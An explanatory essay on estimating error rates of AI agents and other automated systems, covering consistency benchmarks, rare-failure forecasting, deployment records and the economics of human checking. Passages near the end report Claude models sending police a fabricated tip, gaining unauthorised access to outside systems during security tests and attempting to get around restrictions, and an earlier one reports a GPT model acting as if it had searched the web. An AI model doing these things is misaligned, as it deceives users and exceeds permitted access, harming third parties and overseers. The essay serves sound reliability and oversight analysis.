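Toloka also reports each model's pass^5 divided by its single-run success rate. This ratio was 83% for Claude Fable 5, 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 62% for GLM-5.2 and about half for Kimi K3. The ratio tends to rise with accuracy, because a model that rarely fails has few chances to be inconsistent, so the ranking doesn't measure consistency alone. But it does show that some capable models are less consistent than others.

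In May, when the test covered 18 models, its designer, de la Gueronniere (2026), wrote in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that the best model reliably completed about half of the tasks. The failures tended to recur, and different models shared them, so they were not mostly bad luck. Toloka's later post, *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, reports that Fable 5 took the lead but that the gap in comprehension remained. Toloka sells services to companies with this problem, and outsiders can't inspect its private tasks.

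A small coding test gives higher figures. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report on the website of the web framework Ruby on Rails that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on 21 tasks and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Assuming three runs per task, the task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures. The other two failures fell on one or two tasks, so the model solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 58 runs and Opus 4.8 in 50, according to an earlier post by Ruby on Rails (2026). Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the leaders, at 90%, so its poor result on Toloka's test may not carry over to other kinds of work.

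The last column of this table shows what pass^k would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

| Test and agent | Success in one run | Runs (k) | Measured or inferred pass^k | pass^k with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 3 | 69% to 73% | 50% |
| τ-bench Banking, GPT-5.5 | 37% | 4 | 21% | 2% |
| Toloka, Kimi K3 | about 67% | 5 | 33% | about 13% |
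| Ruby on Rails, Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 3 | 86% to 90% | 78% |

In all four cases, pass^k is below the success rate for one run but well above what it would be if every task had the same chance of success. This agrees with METR's finding that agents always succeed on some tasks, always fail on others and have mixed results on the rest. The tests support Rabanser and colleagues' warning that a single run overstates what an agent can do every time. They don't show whether this gap is closing, because none of them has tracked pass^k over several years.

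Even a perfect pass^5 score is weak evidence that an agent's success rate is above 99%. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a task completes five runs without a failure 95% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance does so 99.5% of the time. Five runs will rarely distinguish the two agents, although the first fails ten times as often.

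## Measuring and predicting rare failures

An agent that completes five runs without a failure could still fail up to 45% of the time. That figure is the usual 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate p at which n independent attempts would all succeed only 5% of the time. We find it by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

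| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Days of clean work at 1,000 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 30 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 300 |

A model usually has to be much better than the target to pass such a test. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and even one that fails 0.01% of the time has a 74% chance.

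According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 correct invoices, the chance of an error in the next 3,000 is roughly even.

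### When the bound is too optimistic

The 3/n rule assumes the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Suppose 3,000 test invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the model reads each supplier's layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the share of layouts the model misreads is 9.5%, not 0.1%. For the same reason, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate of 0.025% on variants of one school word problem is weak evidence about other problems.

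The mix of inputs can also change. If a model fails on 0.01% of domestic invoices and 5% of foreign ones, and one invoice in 1,000 is foreign, its overall error rate is 0.015%. If the company expands abroad and one invoice in ten becomes foreign, the error rate rises to 0.5%, though the model is the same.

The old bound does not apply to a new model version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in real ChatGPT conversations, hateful content appeared in 11 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38 from GPT-5.1, 18 from GPT-5.2 and 39 from GPT-5.4. Rates also drifted while a single version was in use, possibly because OpenAI changed the instructions it gives the model.

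Littlewood and Strigini raise a similar problem with repairs to ordinary software. A fix can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in it except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Testing several versions also raises the chance that an unreliable one passes by luck. If a developer tests ten versions that each fail 0.1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes 3,000 trials without a failure.

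METR estimates that measuring an agent's 99% horizon takes about 300 tasks at each length, which is the 3/n rule applied to a 1% failure rate. If 2% of those tasks were faulty, every model's score would level off at 98% and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero, so the share of faulty tasks has to be far below 1%. Telling the rival success curves apart on short tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. For instance, reliably distinguishing a predicted failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes roughly 10,000 independent tasks.

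### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software may be required to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate such reliability. Software at that limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

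Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, measure how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. They did this for six experimental programs. In one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

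A short test can easily miss such joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. Someone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. The same mistake is possible with language models that vote on an answer or check each other's work, since their errors are correlated too.

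Littlewood and Strigini report that debugging improved the reliability of a command and control system slowly. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose about 12-fold, but the estimated average time between failures rose only 3.7-fold. If that trend continued, each tenfold increase in the average time between failures would take about 80 times as much testing. They attribute this slow improvement to testers finding the faults that cause frequent failures early, so each later fix removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. The data come from one conventional program, so the factor of 80 may not apply to language models, but the explanation would hold for any system whose faults differ greatly in frequency.

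Testing is more feasible for systems that receive few inputs and can process them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the aircraft target. Most office uses of language models have far looser targets than aircraft, and developers can run many requests at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up and its answer key can be trusted. For language models, grading time is also a problem, because someone still has to decide whether each output is right. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million correct outputs, and a clerk checking one per minute would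 need 25 working years.

### What safety engineers use besides testing

Since testing can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates, engineers combine it with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini discuss several kinds:

- **A good track record.** If a development method has met its target on all n previous projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify only 92% confidence in the eleventh.
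- **Proofs.** As with machine-checked proofs of AI-written programs, the guarantee covers only what the formal description says.
- **Simple designs and small changes.** Engineers can improve a trusted product one part at a time, provided they understand how the parts interact. This is hard to apply to a language model, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input.
- **Separate safety mechanisms.** A small, independent system blocks dangerous actions whatever the main system does. In the early 1990s, guidelines for the British nuclear industry said that nobody should assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which leads designers to add a separate safeguard.

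The last of these is the easiest to use with a language model. For example, an ordinary program that blocks any payment above $500 limits the damage from each invoice, and engineers can test that program or prove it correct without knowing anything about the model.

Aviation regulators concluded in their software guidelines that no method could estimate such low failure rates with enough confidence, so they required good engineering practice instead of a numerical estimate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't show that a program meets the target. But they also rejected a claim that other writers had attributed to them, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their view, the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so a much stronger claim could be justified for a simple shutdown program than for an air traffic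 control network.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to predict what will happen with many more queries. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Their method has four steps:

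1. Take a sample of queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens or by sampling many replies.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n. This gives the highest score to expect among n queries, which converts back to a probability.

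A straight line means that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time, so that −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 elicits the behaviour 10% of the time and the worst in 100,000 does so 32% of the time.

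Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 queries to predict 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

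These errors apply to the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is often tiny. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold.

The forecast depends on the shape of the tail. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in a large sample usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line straight. If the true pattern is different, the line bends and the forecast gets worse the further it extends. They checked the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude and only for queries from the same source as the test. A line fitted to ten points also varies with the sample.

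For deciding whether to leave a model unchecked, the method is most useful when failures range gradually from rare to common, and less useful for an isolated blind spot. If a model handles every familiar invoice perfectly but always fails on a layout missing from the sample, its scores on the familiar invoices may not reveal the problem.

Risk comes from many low-risk queries combined, as well as from the worst query. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of producing a bad reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad reply. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from samples of 1,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

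### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations that users had with an older model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write another. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they graded a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

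The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It is therefore most useful when rates change substantially from one model to the next.

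The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was about 20-fold. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering could fix. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

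They also searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the 3/n rule, a perfect search of that many conversations would rule out a rate above 0.0004%. They claimed only that no new kind was more common than about 0.003%, because they assumed their automated search might miss anything occurring fewer than ten times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

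Most of the 20 categories concern forbidden content or deception, so we don't know whether the forecasts would be as good for ordinary mistakes. One category, fabricated facts, is closer to ordinary mistakes, and the grader found it in 0.27% of GPT-5.2's replies. An office could apply the same method by running last month's invoices through a new model and comparing the results with those a clerk approved.

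Other researchers try to estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses batches of 1,024 labelled outputs. By the 3/n rule, a batch of that size could exclude only failure rates above 0.3%. The paper's estimates mostly agreed with direct counts down to rates of a few failures in 100,000. The tests used short expressions and small pieces of code, which a program can grade.

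*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished replies are likely to end in the failure, and repeatedly shifts sampling towards them. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling. Some methods of this kind are biased. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces one method's overestimates to a simplifying assumption that parts of the model's internal activity are independent. Biased estimates can lead an office to check more than it needs to or to stop checking too soon.

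### How bad the remaining errors are

A model that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. Suppose model A gets 1% of invoices wrong and each error costs $10. Model B gets 0.5% wrong, but one in 50 of its errors costs $10,000 and the rest cost $10 each. Model A's errors cost an average of $0.10 per invoice, and model B's cost about $1.05.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried to measure such differences. A language model wrote 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, finance and biology, and 21 open models answered them. Other language models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (mostly invented), usually two per answer. Wang then borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes,

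log10 N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. A smaller b means that severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

When language models did the grading, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of b. Wang's main result is higher, at 85 pairs, and is based on "human-consensus scoring". But three people rated only 519 answers, and the paper doesn't explain where the human scores for the rest came from.

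Models with different values of b can make severe errors at about the same rate. In Wang's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions and had b values of 0.66 and 1.12, but each made about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or higher per million questions. Among models with similar accuracy, the published counts of errors at severity 3 or higher differ by at most about 3.5-fold, though Wang concludes that the number of catastrophic errors can differ tenfold.

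Another weakness is that the automated graders flagged about five times as many severe errors as a human did in a pilot check of 100 answers. The people who rated the 519 answers did find a plausible difference between mild and severe errors: 71% of the mildest were failures to recall a fact correctly, while 39% of the most severe were inventions. Wang also reports that severe errors make up a larger share of larger models' errors, but that trend reverses when the calculation includes milder errors.

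These models got at least about half the questions wrong, so the study doesn't show how severe errors are once they become rare. Its failure to predict severe errors is still a useful warning. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. Only 4 of 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5, and the other 17 were all too low.

An office therefore needs to test for severe errors separately. Model B makes a $10,000 error on one invoice in 10,000, so a test of 3,000 invoices has a 74% chance of containing none. To rule out a rate that high, the office would have to check about 30,000 invoices and find no severe errors. A few hundred invoices would show that the model makes cheap mistakes.

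## Error records of AI systems working without review

A system in public use soon handles more cases than any test, so its record could reveal severe errors that a few thousand trials would miss. But public use lacks a test's answer key and known number of questions, so someone has to notice each error and count how many chances the system had to make one.

### Answers above search results

Google's Gemini models write AI Overviews, the answers that appear above ordinary search results, and nobody reviews each one before users see it. The start-up Oumi tested them for the New York Times on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the answers, and repeated the test in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The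 error rate fell from 15% to 9%, which put accuracy just above 90%. Sampling error on that many searches is about one percentage point, so the newer system was better on this test.

Two estimates of how many wrong answers Google's AI Overviews give differ by about a factor of two, and neither is a count of errors in real searches. TechSpot puts the number at over 57 million an hour, based on about 5 trillion searches a year. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) puts it at up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. The higher estimate assumes that every search shows an overview and that one in ten is wrong. The lower one would result from a 9% error rate if half of searches showed an overview.

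In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson rejects the test, objecting that Oumi used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is full of errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. The first two problems probably don't change the overall picture. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong, the true error rates would be about 12% and 6%, which is still a large improvement and still a lot of errors. The third objection is more serious. SimpleQA can't be used to estimate how often the answers are wrong when people look up opening hours or symptoms, so 9% is not the error rate of AI Overviews in general.

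Some of the errors are random. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) notes that the same search can produce a right answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. Searching again might therefore help, but a user normally sees only one answer and has no reason to try again.

Google warns under each answer that it may include mistakes, and leaves users to find them. Checking became harder as accuracy rose. The Decoder reports that the linked sources failed to support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. The share of all answers that were both correct and supported by their links therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have gotten fewer wrong answers from the ordinary results.

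### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with an AI agent, under a plan that removes the reviewing doctor in stages. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the agent can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, but not pain medication, ADHD drugs or injections. Some cases go to a doctor automatically, and doctors review the agent's output for the first 250 patients. After that, Doctronic will check a random 10% of cases, its co-founder told Fortune (2026). A malpractice policy covers the agent, and the state won't enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract.

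Doctronic compared its system's treatment plans with those of physicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that they agreed 99.2% of the time (Medical Economics, 2026). That means four mismatches, which is consistent with a true mismatch rate of up to 1.8%. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription.

Doctors agreed less often with the agent's recommendations to renew. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 9% disagreement rate is about 11 times the 0.8% from urgent care. Without review, about 6.5% of all requests would have ended in a renewal that the doctors disagreed with.

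This figure measures disagreement with doctors, which is not quite an error rate, because two doctors might also disagree about the same renewal. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Doctors were still checking the agent's work, so these results come from supervised use. They also cover too short a period to show whether newer models do better.

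Some errors may come from missing information. If the agent can't know that a hospital stopped a patient's drug last week, a better model would make the same mistake. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

The planned checks can detect common errors but not rare ones. If the agent made no mistakes with the first 250 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. If it then makes ten harmful errors in 10,000 renewals, a random 10% sample has a 35% chance of containing none of them. On average, the sample contains one, and the other nine take effect without review. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, similarly argued in Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale.

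### How driverless taxis established a low rate

Driverless taxis have a much longer record of acting without review than language models do, and their operators count both the crashes and the miles. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, passed one million miles with no human driver in early 2023. According to Waymo (2023), those miles included two collisions of the kind people typically report to the police. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas.

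| Outcome of crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The first row corresponds to about 182 crashes and the last to three serious ones, so the 95% confidence interval for the last reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%.

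Rarer outcomes take more miles to measure. Human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so a company could show that its cars have fewer by driving them less than a million miles without one. For crashes with serious injury or death, the 3/n rule requires about 14 million miles with none. Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles by December 2023 and 22.2 million by June 2024, according to The Verge Today. It still hasn't driven enough to compare deaths alone. If people have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles, average drivers would have a 7% chance of covering Waymo's total distance to date without one, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the usual standard of evidence.

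Waymo has updated its software and cars throughout this period. The next table compares its crash rates with those of human drivers at different points. The first figure is based on only three injury crashes, which Techyes (2023) describes as minor. The next two rows come from Waymo and Waymo (2026).

| Driverless miles so far | Any injury | Airbag deployed | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
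| 7.1 million | 85% lower | – | – |
| 170 million | 82% lower | 83% lower | 92% lower |
| 220 million | 82% lower | 82% lower | 94% lower |
| 271 million | 82% lower | 82% lower | 95% lower |

Waymo's injury crash rate relative to human drivers seems to have stopped falling. The 82% reduction changes slowly because it covers every mile since the start, but for it to stay at 82%, the latest 100 million miles must also have had about 82% fewer injury crashes.

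One possible reason is that Waymo counts every crash, whoever caused it. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the roughly 182 injury crashes. If other drivers hit the Waymo car in most of them, better software can do little to prevent them, and they would set an error floor. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so its totals can't confirm this.

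### Objections to the taxi comparison

Waymo chose the method and published the results itself, although its crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

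According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Austin was the only one of the four markets where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo had driven only 14,000 miles there by June 2024, so a few crashes may have determined the result. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

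Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while people don't tell the police about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. The IIHS researchers therefore judged which crashes a human driver would have reported, and kept 22% of the 736 they examined from several companies. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than that of human drivers, rather than 82% lower.

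The choice of cities matters even more. Waymo's injury rate varies between areas only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is 90% below the San Francisco figure and 66% below the Phoenix one. If Waymo expanded into places with safer drivers, the same cars would look worse by comparison. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

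Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure, which would lower the number of crashes with injuries. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, because if empty seats explained most of the drop in injury crashes, airbag crashes would have fallen by less.

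Critics also say the average human is too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo argues that this average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on today's roads. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven cars, so the age of the cars makes little difference. The study doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones, and Waymo says nobody knows how many miles each group drives.

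Some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, according to the journalist Andrew Hawkins. Waymo counts a crash when another driver hits one of its stopped cars, but crash statistics leave out harm that involves no collision, such as a stopped car delaying an ambulance. Support staff can also give the cars information remotely in difficult situations, so the record measures the software and staff together.

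Despite these objections, Waymo's record is far more informative than the records for search answers and prescriptions, mainly because it includes the miles driven, so a crash rate can be calculated. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. The number of crashes alone would have suggested that the cars were getting worse.

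### Errors that nobody notices

Many mistakes by language models leave no obvious trace. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In one test, which required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

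The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police, who hadn't noticed the tip themselves, learned of it on October 7 and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the police website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

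This tip did little harm, but the same delay would do more harm in routine work. At 1,000 invoices a day, a model that misreads a tenth of them would process 7,200 incorrectly in the 72 days between the tip and its discovery. Delays also make the most recent part of any error record look better than it is. If errors typically take two months to surface, a clean record for the past two months is weak evidence that the system has improved.

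Anthropic's report gives examples but no rates, so we can't tell how often its models do such things. Even when incidents are counted, the rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR.

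It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. That rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mostly because the larger set includes many transcripts in which the model had little or no opportunity to cause such an incident. All four incidents also came from one outside partner's tests, in which a faulty set-up left the model connected to the internet, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four independent ones.

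The wide search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it would have found others. But a search that detects only 47% of incidents has about a 5% chance of finding all four, so at the usual 95% confidence level, this search could have missed about half of similar incidents. The unknown ones may also be harder to detect than the known ones.

Error rates from routine monitoring include only the cases the monitor catches. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. If the monitor catches a tenth of the cases, the true rates are ten times as high. A better monitor would then raise the measured rates even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

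A company can measure how many errors its monitoring misses by having people check a random sample of unflagged outputs. If one unflagged output in 10,000 is wrong, the 3/n rule implies that they need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Easy cases and changing models

Organisations usually automate the easiest cases first. Utah's pilot left out the riskier drugs and passes some of the remaining requests to a doctor. This is sensible, but it distorts comparisons between AI and human error rates. Suppose a clinic's AI agent handles the easy 80% of prescription renewals and gets 1% wrong, while doctors handle the other 20% and get 5% wrong. The agent seems five times as reliable. But if doctors would get only 0.5% of the easy cases wrong, they are twice as reliable as the agent on the same work. To find this out, the clinic would have to give doctors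 a random share of the easy cases.

The agent's record is also weak evidence of how it would do on the difficult renewals it never handled. Waymo's low rates on city streets likewise don't show how its cars would do on a snowy freeway.

Developers often replace a language model with a newer version within months, and a long error record can hide a bad update. Suppose a system has made 300 errors in 300,000 requests, a rate of 0.1%, and the developer then installs a version that fails 0.3% of the time. After another 30,000 requests, the cumulative error rate has risen only to 0.12%. Splitting the record by version reveals the problem but leaves less data for each version. If a severe error happens once in a million requests, a version might be replaced before anyone could measure how often it makes that error.

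The rules for counting incidents can also change. US regulators revised their crash-reporting requirements in June 2025, partway through Waymo's record (Waymo, 2025). A drop in reported incidents after such a change might not mean that fewer occurred.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them by version would make the statistics too weak. It assesses the safety of new software separately, by testing each candidate against a set of criteria before release. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

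## Which tasks can go without human checking

An office that has estimated a system's error rate can work out whether a person should check each output. Let e be the error rate, d the share of errors that a check catches, L the loss from each error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Without checking, errors cost an average of eL per output. With checking, the office pays c and still loses e(1 − d)L to the errors that the checker misses. Checking therefore pays when

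e × d × L > c.

Suppose an uncaught error on an invoice costs $500, and a clerk catches 80% of errors at a cost of $2 per check. If the model gets 1% of invoices wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $4, so checking is worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, each check prevents an average loss of only $0.40, and the office should stop checking. The break-even error rate is c/(dL), where c is the cost of a check, d is the share of errors the clerk catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. In this example it is 0.5%.

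The office must check about 600 invoices without finding an error to show, by the 3/n rule, that a model's error rate is below 0.5%. Those checks cost $1,200. If the true error rate is 0.1%, ending the checks then saves $1.60 per invoice, which recovers the cost of the test within 750 invoices. However, a model with that error rate has only a 55% chance of processing 600 invoices without an error, so the office may need a longer test.

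A checker can also choose how long to spend on each output, which Lijo (2026) models as a search in *Counting the Bandages*. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance of a remaining error is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. Reaching that level takes about 12 minutes if the model errs on 10% of drafts, and less than one minute if it errs on 1%.

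In this example, a model that improves from 10% errors to 1% saves more than 11 minutes per draft but leaves just as many errors in the finished work. The finished work has fewer errors only once the model's own error rate falls below 0.85%, the point at which checking stops.

Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who believes the model errs on 1% of drafts when it really errs on 10% saves 12 minutes on each draft but loses about 46 minutes later to the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer instead of a person. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when he told it the true rate.

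### Where the average loss misleads

The average loss per error is not enough to decide whether to check outputs when a single error could be ruinous. Suppose one invoice in a million triggers a payment of $1 million that the company can't recover and that bankrupts it. The expected loss is $1 per invoice, so a check that catches 80% of errors is worth $0.80, less than its $2 cost. Yet at 1,000 invoices a day, the company has a 31% chance of going bankrupt within a year. It should therefore block large payments until a person approves them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise get a good average.

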